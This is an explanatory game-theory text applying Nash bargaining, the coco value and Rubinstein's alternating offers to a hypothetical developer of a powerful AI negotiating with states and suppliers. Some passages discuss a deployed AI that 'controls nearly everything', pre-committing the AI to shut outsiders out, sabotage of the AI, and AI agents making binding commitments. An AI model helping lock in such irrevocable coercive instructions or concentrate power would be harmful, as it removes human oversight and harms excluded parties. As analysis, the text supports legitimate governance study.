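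If nobody can commit to a threat, each side expects the other to do what is best for itself after the talks fail. The others would adapt, because that gives them 2 instead of −6 if the developer deploys and −10 instead of −14 if it shuts them out. The developer would simply deploy, because that gives it 88 instead of 84 if the others adapt and 70 instead of 60 if they don't. These are the only credible choices, so the disagreement point is again the go-alone outcome, and the deal gives the developer 93 and the others 7.

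If only the developer can commit, it commits to shutting the others out, knowing that they will adapt. The gap is then 94, and the deal gives the developer 97 and the others 3.

| Who can commit | Disagreement point | Developer | The others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88 and 2 | 93 | 7 |
| Only the developer | 84 and −10 | 97 | 3 |
| Only the others | 70 and −6 | 88 | 12 |
| Both | 70 and −6 | 88 | 12 |

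The developer gains 4 points from being able to commit if the others cannot, and nothing if they can. The others gain 5 points from being able to commit if the developer cannot, and 9 if it can. When both can commit, the order does not matter. The developer deploys if it commits first, since it expects the others to obstruct either way, and the others obstruct if they commit first.

### Hurting the other side and helping oneself

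Lowering the other side's disagreement payoff helps a party as much as raising its own, so a threat is worth making if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the party making it.

If bargaining fails, shutting out others who adapt lowers the developer's payoff by 4 and the others' by 12, so the gap grows by 8 and the developer gets 4 more from a deal. Obstructing a developer that deploys lowers the others' payoff by 8 and the developer's by 18, so the gap shrinks by 10 and the others get 5 more from a deal. If the others are already obstructing, shutting them out lowers the developer's payoff by another 10 and theirs by only another 8, so the threat no longer helps the developer.

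A threat that would hurt both sides equally gives a player no advantage. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's games, a player can cut both players' payoffs from 1 to 0, and the solution still gives each player 1. They also examine "spoilers", such as a small member of a lending syndicate who holds up a restructuring. A spoiler's position is worth less because holding up the deal would hurt the spoiler too.

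Law could also remove the developer's gain from this threat. If shutting the others out brought the developer a penalty worth 8, its payoff from doing so would fall from 84 to 76, the gap would return to 86, and the threat would gain it nothing. But somebody would have to be able to collect the penalty after the deployment, and a law against going alone faces the same difficulty.

The strength of the others' threat depends on how much the developer needs them. If the AI could run on chips and power that the developer already had, obstruction might lower the developer's payoff by only 8 instead of 18. The gap would stay at 86, and obstructing would be no better for the others than adapting.

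Sabotage could work differently, since it might both hurt the developer and help the others. Suppose an attack has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the AI before deployment, which would restore the old payoffs of 1 and 10, and otherwise leaves the go-alone outcome unchanged. The expected payoffs are then 70.6 for the developer and 3.6 for the others, a gap of 67, and the deal gives them 83.5 and 16.5. The threat is credible because the others prefer 3.6 to the 2 they get if the developer goes alone unopposed.

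If the developer had committed to shutting the others out after a failed attack, they would expect −6 from attacking and would no longer want to attack. But committing to the attack as a threat would still improve their deal, because the gap would be 73.4, which would give them 13.3. The threat would work even against heavy retaliation because the developer would lose so much more from sabotage than they would.

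Two parties can guarantee themselves the same payoff and still differ in threat power. Kohlberg and Neyman give a game in which each player can guarantee itself 0, the set of possible payoffs is symmetric, and the largest total payoff is 3. Nash's solution gives the first player 2 and the second 1, rather than 1.5 each, because the first player has a move that puts it 1 ahead whatever the second does.

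In the AI example, the developer can guarantee itself 70 and the others can guarantee themselves −10, but no pair of actions leads to both payoffs at once. Splitting the surplus equally from there would give 90 and 10 instead of 88 and 12. The guaranteed payoffs combine the worst that each side could do to the other, and leave out how much carrying out a threat would hurt the side that made it.

### The cooperative and competitive parts of a game

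Other theorists proposed their own ways of dividing the gains. Howard Raiffa's 1953 arbitration scheme gives both parties equal gains over their threat payoffs, Selten defined a value directly from axioms in 1960, and Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal used the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in 1978. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that all of these give the same result as Nash's solution when there are two parties, payoffs are transferable and everyone knows the game. With unlimited one-for-one transfers, each of the rules that start from threats splits the surplus equally, so the parties face the same contest over the gap between their threat payoffs.

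Kalai and Kalai also give a simple way to compute the answer. They split each pair of payoffs into an average, which both parties share, and a difference, which one gains and the other loses. Deploying against obstruction gives

(70, −6) = (32, 32) + (38, −38).

The parties have identical interests in the game made up of the averages and opposite interests in the game made up of the differences. Kalai and Kalai add the best outcome of the cooperative game to the value of the competitive one to get the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. An agreed deployment gives the best average, 50, and the competitive game is worth 38 to the developer and −38 to the others. The coco value is therefore 50 + 38 = 88 for the developer and 50 − 38 = 12 for the others.

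The method extends to parties who know different things. In one example, two hot-dog sellers choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach that has 200 on a sunny day and none on a cloudy one. Sun and clouds are equally likely. One seller earns $1 per hot dog and the other earns $2. If neither knows the weather, the best expected total is $240, and the coco value gives them $95 and $145. If the $1 seller knows the weather in advance, the best expected total rises to $260, and that seller gets the entire $20 increase, making the division $115 and $145.

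A developer probably knows more than anyone else about its AI. But Kalai and Kalai require that the facts behind the private information can be checked afterwards, as the weather can. If the developer's private information is an estimate of the chance of an accident, one deployment gives little evidence of whether that estimate was right.

Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only one that satisfies six axioms. These include efficiency and a rule that a party whose payoff is higher than the other's under every possible joint plan must not get less than the other in the deal. Under the axiom most important for threats, taking an action away from a party can never raise its payoff, so developers never lose by having the power to shut others out. A shorter companion piece, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), argues that an arbitrator would naturally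 reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them. That principle is reasonable if the option is a better product or a cheaper supplier, but much harder to accept if the option is to ruin everybody else, and some theorists have looked for rules that reward threats less.

They do not claim that the coco value describes how people behave. Much of their discussion is about an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair result. An arbitrator who followed the value as a recommendation would award the others 5 points for their ability to obstruct. If the others could not obstruct, the arbitrator would award the developer 4 points for its ability to shut them out.

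### When payoffs are not transferable

Kalai and Kalai's companion piece shows how much side payments can matter. Two sellers again choose between an airport, now with 80 customers, and a beach with 200. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1. Each threatens to go to the beach, and if both did, they would make $300 and $100. Without side payments, Nash's solution is to toss a coin for the beach, which gives them $420 and $140 on average. With side payments, the $3 seller always takes the beach and pays the other $160, so they get $440 and $240.

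Transfers also affect which threats are worth making. Suppose that in the AI example the developer must give up two points for every point the others gain, perhaps because what they want is expensive for it to provide. An agreement that gives the developer x and the others y must satisfy x + 2y = 100. The earlier formula still applies if the others' payoffs are doubled.

| | The others adapt | The others obstruct |
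|---|---|---|
| The developer deploys | 88 − 4 = 84 | 70 + 12 = 82 |
| The developer shuts the others out | 84 + 20 = 104 | 60 + 28 = 88 |

Shutting the others out now produces the larger gap whatever they do. If both sides commit, the developer threatens to shut the others out, they threaten to obstruct, and the gap is 88. The developer gets (100 + 88) ÷ 2 = 94, and the others get 3. If both sides can make only credible threats, the gap is 84, and the developer gets 92 and the others 4. Commitment on both sides therefore gains the developer 2 points, whereas it cost the developer 5 with one-for-one transfers. Harming the others is a more effective threat here because each point they concede to avoid harm is worth two to the developer.

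In this case the exchange rate is the same everywhere on the frontier. If the frontier is curved, the rate depends on the deal, the deal depends on the threats, and the threats depend on the rate, so all three have to be found together. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, describe Shapley's method for this. It multiplies each party's payoffs by some factor, treats the results as transferable, and works out the deal. It keeps the factors only if the parties could reach that deal without actual transfers. For two parties, this gives the same answer as Nash's game, and there is always exactly one such answer.

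### A Kalai–Smorodinsky version

Kalai and Rosenthal's game gives the same 88 and 12 as Nash's if the parties can transfer payoffs without limit. The two games can reward different threats when the possible agreements are restricted, for example by the earlier law barring any agreement that gives the developer more than 95.

| Who can commit | Nash, with the cap | Kalai–Smorodinsky, with the cap |
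|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93 and 7 | 92.1 and 7.9 |
| Only the developer | 95 and 5 | 92.1 and 7.9 |
| Both | 88 and 12 | 84.8 and 15.2 |

Under Nash's rule, a developer that is the only party able to commit still threatens to shut the others out, and it gets everything the cap allows. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, it would get 91.7 with the threat and 92.1 without it. Shutting the others out raises their best possible gain from 10 to 26, while the cap allows the developer's to rise only from 7 to 11. The rule divides the surplus in proportion to those best gains, so the threat leaves the developer worse off.

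A cap that barely changes the deal when threats are fixed could therefore remove a reason to threaten, but only if the parties bargain by comparing what each could hope to get.

In *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement*, Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2011) extend the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to problems with a set of possible outcomes but no disagreement point. The extended rule selects both a compromise and the disagreement outcome that serves as its reference, so nobody chooses a threat. Their approach follows Vartiainen (2007), who did the same with Nash's rule in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* by choosing the compromise and the reference outcome together to maximise the product of gains.

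If the reference outcome had to be one of the four in the AI example, Vartiainen's method would pick the one where the developer shuts the others out and they obstruct. That outcome has the smallest total, 46, so it leaves the most to gain, and the deal would be 87 and 13. But in Nash's game the developer would not threaten to shut the others out when they obstruct, because it gets more by simply deploying. These solutions suit an arbitrator who needs a reference point and has none, but they are of little use for predicting which threats the parties would make.

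### Who could bind a developer or a state

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling asked how people can commit themselves to threats and promises. A few years later Selten acknowledged that the cooperative theory had assumed they could.

A party that has committed to a threat is tempted to back down once the talks have failed. In the example, the developer would gain 4 points by deploying without shutting the others out, and the others would gain 8 by adapting instead of obstructing. To hold each party to its threat, a commitment device must impose a penalty for backing down of more than 4 points on the developer and more than 8 on the others.

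A company can sign a contract that penalizes it for backing down from a threat, but courts may refuse to enforce an agreement to harm outsiders. A developer that controls nearly everything after deployment could probably ignore the court. The developer might do better to instruct the AI in advance to shut the others out if there is no deal by a certain date, and then give up its power to cancel the instruction. For the threat to be credible, the others would have to be able to check both steps, and the AI would have to follow the instruction reliably.

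A state can write retaliation into law or a treaty, but its legislature can repeal the law and its allies can leave the treaty. Obstruction also needs many governments and companies to act together, and each might prefer to adapt and leave the obstruction to the others. They could make the threat easier to keep by imposing restrictions before the talks start. An export ban already in force needs no new decision if the talks fail, but it hurts both sides in the meantime.

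A commitment can be useful even if it is uncertain. Suppose obstruction requires a vote in parliament, and both sides think the vote has a 40 per cent chance of passing. The expected disagreement payoffs are 80.8 and −1.2, the gap between them is 82, and the deal is 91 and 9. The others gain 2 points, which is 40 per cent of what they would gain from a certain threat.

Threats can also cause the talks to fail. In Nash's game this never happens, because the parties are rational and know each other's threats. Suppose instead that the others' commitment to obstruct creates some chance of a breakdown. They then get 12 if the talks succeed and −6 if the talks fail. Without the threat they get 7, so it is worth making only if the chance of a breakdown is below about 28 per cent. For a developer that alone can commit to shutting the others out, the limit is about 31 per cent.

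People might well refuse a deal that gives them 3 out of 100, even if refusing leaves them with −10. Kalai and Kalai cite experiments in which players tend towards fair play, sometimes against their own material interest. Kalai and Kalai left face-to-face tests of their own theory to future work. Anger could also make a threat credible. If the others got enough satisfaction from obstructing to outweigh its material cost, their payoff from it would be above 2, and they would obstruct even without having committed to it.

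### Threats in a long relationship

In Nash's game, a party carries out its threat only after talks have failed, when it has nothing left to gain by doing so. In a longer relationship, parties can act on their threats while still negotiating. For example, two countries bargaining over a trade treaty affect each other through their existing tariffs.

Abreu and Pearce model two equally patient parties who choose an action and a demand in every period. The parties collect the payoffs from their actions as they go and can sign a binding contract at any time. On its own, this model predicts very little, since almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that either party is a stubborn type, which announces a fixed strategy at the start and follows it. Ordinary parties pretend to be stubborn, and each waits for the other to give in.

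As the chance that a party really is stubborn shrinks towards zero, each party can secure almost exactly its payoff from Nash's threat game by demanding that payoff in every period, accepting nothing less, and carrying out Nash's threat while it waits. In the AI example, the others would demand 12 and obstruct, and the developer would demand 88 and deploy alone. These demands are compatible, so the parties could sign at once.

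Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, formalise a way of choosing among the equilibria of Nash's original game that he suggested but did not pursue. They apply the same reasoning to repeated games with contracts and conclude that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's setting. A party has a reason to keep obstructing today if doing so affects the deal it can get tomorrow.

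This fits a years-long dispute over chip exports better than it fits the deployment of an AI that controls nearly everything. After such a deployment, the others may be unable to impose a cost of 18 on the developer in any later period. The results also depend on binding contracts. Abreu and Pearce report that without them a wide range of outcomes remains possible, even if the parties may be stubborn.

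Schwarz and Sonin, in *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, assume that neither side can commit to anything. An aggressor threatens war to extract concessions, and the weaker side does better to make them in a continuous stream than all at once, because the aggressor has a reason to keep the peace only while it expects more. If an agreement with the developer were not binding, the others would have a similar reason to hand over their chips and electricity gradually.

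### Commitments by AI agents

The developer and the other parties may leave some of the bargaining to AI agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that advanced AIs might make credible commitments that humans cannot. Interpretability tools, which let people inspect an AI's internal workings, might make its commitments verifiable. An AI might also hand its later decisions to a successor trained to decide in a particular way.

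In the Center's model, each agent commits to a program that determines both its demand and its threat, Nash's term for what it will do if bargaining fails. A program can respond to the other agent's program. For example, an agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other will eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if they disagree.

Conditional commitments could neutralise a threat without making a new one. Suppose the others' agent commits to obstruct if the developer's agent has committed to shutting them out, and to adapt otherwise. The gap is then 74 if the developer makes the threat and 86 if it does not, so the developer would rather not make it. The deal is 93 for the developer and 7 for the others, the same as with credible threats only. The others get 4 points more than if they had no answer to the threat. But they would get 12 by committing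 to obstruct unconditionally, so they would need some other reason to keep the commitment conditional, such as fear that the talks will collapse.

In Nash's game, the parties commit to threats, see each other's threats, and then make their demands simultaneously. AI agents might also commit to demands. If a developer's agent could commit first to accepting nothing below 97.9, the others would have to choose between 2.1 and their disagreement payoff of 2. The others' agent might prevent this by refusing to learn about the commitment until it had made its own. The Center notes that this is risky because the other side may try the same.

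The Center's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that there is no private information. It does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments. It also leaves out the choices of the human developers who train the agents. Those choices matter a great deal because a developer that can retrain its agent can also release it from a threat.

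If both agents lock in incompatible demands, they carry out their policies for failed talks. With the threats from Nash's game, the developer gets 70 and the others get −6, for a total of 64, which is 36 less than under an agreement. Parties that could not commit to anything would lose 10 if their talks failed.

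## One developer facing several parties

In Nash's game of choosing threats, the others get 12 of the 100 points because they bargain and obstruct as one party. In practice the others would be governments, chip makers and power companies, and the developer could try to win some of them over. Suppose the others are two identical parties, A and B, who together have the same threats as before.

Two-party theory doesn't cover this case, because talks among three parties can fail in more than one way. All three might act alone, or two might agree and leave out the third. In 1963 Harsanyi proposed a solution that combines Nash's threats with a formula Shapley published in 1953. His procedure is hard to compute, but Kohlberg and Neyman showed in 2021 that a short formula gives the same answer, which they call "the value".

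### Averaging over coalitions

A coalition is any group of parties, including a single party or all of them. A party's value takes three steps.

1. For each coalition that includes the party, take the contest over the payoff gap from Nash's game, now between that coalition and everyone outside it. Each side acts as one player, and its payoff is its members' total. The value of this contest is the coalition's threat power.
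2. Average the threat power of all such coalitions of the same size.
3. Average the results over all sizes.

The coalition of all parties has no opponents, so its threat power is the largest total the parties can reach, 100. With only two parties, the developer gets 88, the average of 76 and 100, as in Nash's game.

With three parties we need one more number, the threat power of the developer and A against B. Suppose that if B obstructed by itself, the pair would get 86 and B would get −4, a gap of 90. (These numbers are invented too.) The developer's value is then

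(76 + 90 + 100) ÷ 3 = 88.7.

A coalition's threat power is minus that of its opponents. The developer and B together have 90, so A alone has −90. The developer alone has 76, so A and B together have −76. A and the developer together have 90, so the two pairs that include A average 7. All three together have 100, which makes A's value (−90 + 7 + 100) ÷ 3, or about 5.7. B's value is the same.

Kohlberg and Neyman give a second way to reach these figures. The parties enter a room in random order, and each receives the threat power of the group in the room just after it enters, averaged over all possible orders. The developer is equally likely to enter first, second or third, so it receives the average of 76, 90 and 100.

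Shapley's original method starts from the payoffs that coalitions can guarantee themselves. As in the two-party case, these payoffs leave out the harm a threat does to the party making it. Kohlberg and Neyman show the problem with two firms that sell the same product at different costs. Either firm can flood the market and leave the other with nothing, so Shapley's method splits the monopoly profit equally. But flooding the market hurts the high-cost firm more. If the low-cost firm could earn 100 as a monopolist and the other only 80, the value, which accounts for this difference, gives them 60 and 40.

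They also prove that only this formula satisfies five axioms. Four of them adapt Shapley's: the parties reach the largest total, interchangeable players get the same amount, a player who affects nobody and has nothing at stake gets zero, and the value of two unrelated games played side by side is the sum of their values. The fifth, balanced threats, gives everyone zero if every coalition has a threat power of zero.

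The formula assumes that any coalition can act together and bind itself to its threat. A and B bargain separately in the example, but the figure of 76 depends on the assumption that they would obstruct together if the developer stood alone. If they could not bind themselves to obstruct, the developer would threaten to shut both of them out, with a gap of 94. With that gap, and a gap of 98 between a pair and the party left out, the developer would get 97.3 and A and B 1.3 each.

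### Vetoes and substitutes

In the example, A and B get 11.3 between them, slightly less than the 12 they would get as one bloc. How much they lose by bargaining separately depends on how well one of them can obstruct without the other. If neither can obstruct alone, the developer needs only one of them on its side. Suppose the developer and that party would then get 96 together and the party left out would get −2, so that the gap rises from 90 to 98.

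| Gap between the developer with one party and the party left out | Developer | A and B, each | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 84 | 8 | 16 |
| 88 | 88 | 6 | 12 |
| 90 | 88.7 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| 98 | 91.3 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 92 | 4 | 8 |

When A and B bargain as a bloc, they get 12 in every row. That is 0.7 more than they get separately when the gap is 90, and 3.3 more when it is 98. When the gap is 76, it is 4 less, because one party can then obstruct as effectively as both.

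That last case could arise if A controlled the chips and B the electricity, and the developer needed both to run its AI at full scale. Each would hold a veto, and together they would get more than a single party with one veto. If both sold chips and either could supply enough, the developer could play them off against each other. The effect grows with the number of parties. If any one of nine suppliers could obstruct as effectively as all nine together, the developer would get 78.4. If it needed only one of the nine, it would get 97.6.

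Kohlberg and Neyman find the same pattern with officials who can block other people's projects. If one official can approve or reject all the projects of a large population, the position is worth a quarter of the total output. If two officials must both approve, their positions are together worth 42 per cent. If either one's approval is enough, they are together worth about 8 per cent. Merging the two offices would therefore lower bribes where both approvals are needed and raise them where one is enough.

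The threat of punishment can quickly reduce the value of these positions. In Kohlberg and Neyman's earlier version, the position loses three quarters of its value if an official who blocks the projects without good reason can expect a punishment worth half the output that blocking would destroy.

The developer gains less from playing A off against B if B would be a poor replacement. Kohlberg and Neyman also consider a similar case, in which an official can grant only one licence. If two applicants have projects worth 100 each, the official's position is worth 66.7. If the second project is worth only 40, the official's position is worth 56.7, because threatening to license the weaker applicant would do less damage.

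### Threats that only limit the deal

Under the value, every coalition's threat affects the deal, even if the coalition would never want to leave. Each extra point in the gap between a pair and the party left out gives the developer another third of a point. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, keep Nash's product of gains over each party's own disagreement payoff, but let a coalition block a division if it could leave and give every member more. A threat that doesn't block any division near the solution has no effect on it.

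Ray and Vohra derive this from Nash's axioms, adapted to several parties, plus one new axiom. Suppose the parties have two possible divisions, neither of which any coalition can block, and one of them is a solution. The new axiom requires that there be some way to scale up both divisions, possibly by a different factor for each party, so that the scaled-up solution is still a solution when the coalitions' threats stay the same. Ray and Vohra call this a weak requirement because it adds something only when both divisions were solutions to begin with. Without it, other rules become possible, including one that subtracts from each party's payoff the average it could get from the coalitions it might join.

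In the AI example, suppose the disagreement payoffs are 88 for the developer and 1 each for A and B. If no coalition has a useful threat, the three parties split the surplus of 10 equally, so the developer gets 91.3 and A and B get 4.3 each. (The value gives the same figures when the gap is 98, but this is a coincidence.) The developer gets less than the 93 it had against a single party because the surplus is now split three ways instead of two. If A and B merged into one party, their total would fall from 8.7 to 7. This seems odd, and unequal weights remove the effect. If the developer has a weight of one half and A and B have one quarter each, the developer gets 93 again.

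Obstruction gives A and B no leverage under this rule, because if they left the talks together and obstructed, they would get −6 between them, which is worse than any deal they might sign. Ray and Vohra count only what a coalition would get for itself, not the harm it would do to everyone else. The 12 points that the others get in Nash's game depend on that harm.

A coalition between the developer and A can still block the three-way deal. In the case where one party can't obstruct alone, the pair would get 96, which is 7 more than the 89 they get separately. Splitting the 7 equally gives the developer 91.5 and A 4.5, both more than in the three-way deal. The developer and B could do the same. Raising the developer's share of the three-way deal to 91.5 removes its reason to leave with either of them, and A and B then get 4.25 each. If the pair could get only 95, the same split would give them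 91 and 4, and the three-way deal would stand unchanged.

Ray and Vohra require a breakaway coalition to divide its payoff by the same rule as everyone else. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel's 2010 bargaining model lets the coalition choose any division, which helps the developer. If the developer and one other party can get 96 and divide it as they like, the party left out can't keep more than 4, so the deal gives 92 to the developer and 4 each to A and B.

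The difference grows if the developer needs only one of A and B. Suppose the developer and either one of them could get 99 together, so the other adds nothing beyond the 1 it gets anyway. Under Ray and Vohra's rule, the developer gets 93 and A and B get 3.5 each. If breakaway coalitions can offer any terms, A and B undercut each other until both are down to 1, and the developer gets 98. Being able to make a side deal on any terms is therefore worth up to 5 points to the developer, half of the whole surplus.

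Ray and Vohra also leave open whether to subtract a lone party's fallback. They distinguish the payoff a party gets when nobody has formed any arrangement from the payoff it gets by going off on its own. Suppose that until someone acts, the parties keep their payoffs from before the AI existed, which are 1 for the developer and 5 each for A and B. The rule then subtracts only those amounts, and the 88 the developer could get alone is the least it will accept. An equal split of the gains would give the developer about 31, which it would refuse, so the deal gives it exactly 88 and leaves A and B with 6 each. The developer gets none of the surplus over going alone, and A and B get their shares without threatening anyone. The split therefore depends heavily on the payoffs the parties receive while they negotiate.

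### Keeping a bloc together

Suppose A and B have formed a bloc and can bind themselves to obstruct, so that the deal would be 88 for the developer and 6 for each of them. The developer could approach A privately. If the developer and A bargained jointly against B, with a gap of 98, they would get 99 and B would get 1. That is 5 more than the 94 they had between them before, and if they shared the gain equally, A would get 8.5. With a gap of 90, they would gain only 1.

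The private deal is worthwhile whenever the gap is above 88, which is also exactly when A and B gain by forming a bloc. The developer would therefore gain by breaking up any bloc worth forming, so the bloc's members need a way to bind themselves to each other as well as to their threat. With a gap of 98, a treaty would have to punish a separate deal by more than 5 points to rule out every offer the developer would gain by making.

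A member can also leave without joining the developer. If A and B are restricting exports to improve their terms, both lose sales, but a party that drops out still benefits from the other's restrictions. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025), a revision of their earlier paper, analyses a similar problem in which three countries pay to control pollution and each benefits equally from the total reduction. If the countries are identical, full cooperation is worth 10.39 in the paper's units. But a country that left while the other two kept cooperating would get 3.50, and giving all three enough to stay would take 10.49. The shortfall is only about 1 per cent, but it rules out an agreement among all three.

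In one example, three identical firms fix prices, and their cartel survives because no firm gains by leaving. If one left, the other two would each earn more by competing than by staying together, so the cartel would collapse. The firm that left would then earn a quarter of the full cartel's profit instead of the third it would earn by staying. A government thinking of leaving an export-control agreement faces the same question of whether the others would continue without it. If they would, it can keep the benefit and avoid the cost, but if its departure would end the controls, it loses the better terms along with everyone else.

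## Alternating offers and the option to walk away

Nash's formula leaves out how the parties negotiate. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, in which two parties take turns making offers that the other can accept or refuse. The paper shows which division they will agree on, and later work used its model to ask whether the developer's 88 belongs in the disagreement point.

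### Rubinstein's game

Two parties bargain over how to divide something of total size 1. Party 1 proposes a division. If party 2 accepts, the game ends. If party 2 refuses, one period passes and party 2 makes a counter-offer, which party 1 can accept or refuse, and so on. The talks have no last round, and past offers are not binding. Both parties lose from delay because each values a payoff in the next period at only a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This fraction is the party's discount factor, and it is higher for a more patient party.

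If the parties could commit to their demands, almost any division could result, as in the Nash demand game. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, follow Schelling in doubting that people can often bind themselves this way. Rubinstein's game therefore allows only credible threats. Each party's plan must be best for that party at every point in the game, including points the plan would never lead to. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

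Before Rubinstein, Ståhl studied talks that have a last round. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9. With one round, party 1 proposes and takes everything. With two, party 2 would take everything if talks reached the second round, which is worth 0.9 to it now, so party 1 has to offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1. Party 1 keeps 0.91 with three rounds, 0.181 with four, and 0.837 with five. As the number of rounds grows, these swings shrink and party 1's share approaches 0.526.

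To find that figure directly, let x be party 1's share when it proposes and y its share when party 2 proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make refusing pointless:

- Party 2 accepts 1 − x if it equals the value of refusing and proposing a period later: 1 − x = δ₂(1 − y).
- Party 1 accepts y on the same terms: y = δ₁x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = δ₂(1 − δ₁x), so

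x = (1 − δ₂) ÷ (1 − δ₁δ₂).

With both discount factors at 0.9, party 1's share x is 0.1 ÷ 0.19 = 0.526, and party 2 gets 0.474. If party 2 refused, it could get 0.526 a period later, which is worth 0.474 now.

Shaked and Sutton found a short proof that this equilibrium is the only one, even when the parties' behavior can depend on earlier offers and responses. Let m be the lowest share party 1 gets in any equilibrium where it proposes first, and M the highest share party 2 gets in any equilibrium where it proposes first. Party 2 gets at most δ₂M from refusing, so it accepts anything above that, and m is at least 1 − δ₂M. Party 1 gets at least δ₁m from refusing, so M is at most 1 − δ₁m. Together these give m ≥ 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁m), so m is at least the x found above. Since an equilibrium with exactly that share exists, m equals x. The same argument with highest and lowest exchanged shows that party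 1 can't get more than x either. The parties agree on the first offer.

### When offers come quickly

Going first is an advantage, but a small one if replies are quick. If both parties have the same discount factor, the first proposer gets 52.6 per cent when it is 0.9, 50.25 per cent at 0.99 and 50.03 per cent at 0.999.

For unequal patience, it is easier to use yearly discount rates, r₁ and r₂. If offers are τ years apart, 1 − δ₂ is close to r₂τ and 1 − δ₁δ₂ is close to (r₁ + r₂)τ. The τ cancels, and as it shrinks to zero party 1's share approaches

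r₂ ÷ (r₁ + r₂).

Two parties with equal discount rates get equal shares, while a party whose rate is twice the other's gets a third. A developer that a race has made impatient would therefore get a smaller share. The calculations below assume equal rates and little time between offers.

The result depends on each party losing a fraction of its payoff with each period of delay. If each party instead loses a fixed amount per period, then according to Binmore and colleagues, the first proposer gets everything if it loses less than the other party, however small the difference. If it loses more, it gets only the amount the other party loses in one period. The thing being divided must also be finely divisible. If the parties can agree only on whole cents of a dollar, and waiting a period reduces their payoffs by less than 1 per cent, every division is an equilibrium. That could matter for an AI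 with only a few possible sets of aims, unless the parties use lotteries to create intermediate outcomes.

With a third party, the equilibrium may also no longer be unique. In Shaked's example, three parties take turns to propose a division, and the other two must both accept it. If their discount factors are at least 0.5, any division can be an equilibrium, because a party that asks for more can expect a refusal from someone whom the later talks would then favour. If A and B bargained with the developer as separate parties under these rules, patience alone would not determine what each of them got.

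### What belongs in the disagreement point

In Rubinstein's game, the parties settle because they are impatient. They might also settle because they fear the talks will collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, analyse a separate game for each motive. Each game has one equilibrium, which approaches Nash's solution as the motive to settle becomes negligible. However, the utilities and the disagreement point have to fit the motive. If the parties fear a collapse, the utilities represent their preferences over gambles, so a party's risk aversion affects its share. If they are only impatient, the utilities represent their preferences about delay.

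In their survey, Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways talks can fail to produce a deal: an outside event can break them off, they can continue forever, or one party can leave. The developer's 88 could be its payoff in any of these cases.

Suppose a breakdown that neither party chose would leave them with 88 and 2, and each refusal carries a 1 per cent chance of such a breakdown. A party that refuses an offer risks only the amount by which a deal would exceed its breakdown payoff. The parties are then playing Rubinstein's game over the surplus of 10, with a discount factor of 0.99, and the deal is about 93 and 7.

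Suppose instead that the developer has already deployed the AI, so it gets its 88 and the others get their 2 while the talks continue. Economists call a payoff received during talks an inside option. Delay postpones only the surplus of 10, so the deal again gives the developer 93 and the others 7.

The result changes if neither side receives anything while they talk and the developer can leave at any moment to collect 88, which is then its outside option. The others offer 88, the developer accepts, and the others keep the whole surplus of 12, as if the developer had no bargaining power beyond its ability to leave.

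The gap is widest when going alone is worth about half the total. In the table, the others always get 2 if the developer goes alone.

| Developer's go-alone payoff | As the disagreement point | As an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 69 and 31 | 50 and 50 |
| 50 | 74 and 26 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 | 79 and 21 | 60 and 40 |
| 88 | 93 and 7 | 88 and 12 |

An outside option worth 40 doesn't affect the deal, because the developer would get 50 without it. Economists call this the outside-option principle. The ability to leave matters only if a party would get more by leaving than it would otherwise get from the talks, and then the deal gives it exactly what it would get by leaving.

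The principle gives a slightly different answer if the parties keep their payoffs from before the AI existed, 1 for the developer and 10 for the others, until someone deploys it. Without the option to leave, the developer would get 45.5 and the others 54.5. With an outside option of 88, the developer still gets 88 and the others 12.

Real talks may involve both impatience and a risk of breakdown, and the survey gives a formula for this case. Let λ be the yearly rate at which outside events break off the talks, and r the discount rate of both parties. If the parties get nothing while they talk, the disagreement payoffs are the breakdown payoffs multiplied by λ ÷ (λ + r). The developer's share is then

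50 + 43 × λ ÷ (λ + r).

The formula gives the developer 50 when there is no risk of breakdown, rising towards 93 as that risk (λ) becomes much larger than the discount rate (r). But the developer could get 88 by walking away, so the formula matters only if it gives more than 88, which requires λ to be more than 7.6 times r. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the risk of breakdown would have to exceed 38 per cent a year.

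### Why leaving can be an empty threat

A developer that could get 40 by leaving might demand 69, the amount it would get if 40 were its disagreement payoff. If the others refuse and offer 50, the developer can leave with 40, refuse and start another round that will end near 50, or accept 50 now. Accepting is best, and the others know this, so they can ignore the threat to leave.

With an outside option of 88, the developer would leave if the others offered 50, so they have to offer 88. If it demands 93, they can refuse and offer 88 again, because leaving would also give it 88 and waiting would only delay that. The developer can do a little better by proposing first, because waiting hurts the others too. With discount factors of 0.9, it can ask for 89.2, since the 12 the others would get a period later is worth 10.8 to them now. This advantage disappears as the time between offers approaches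 zero.

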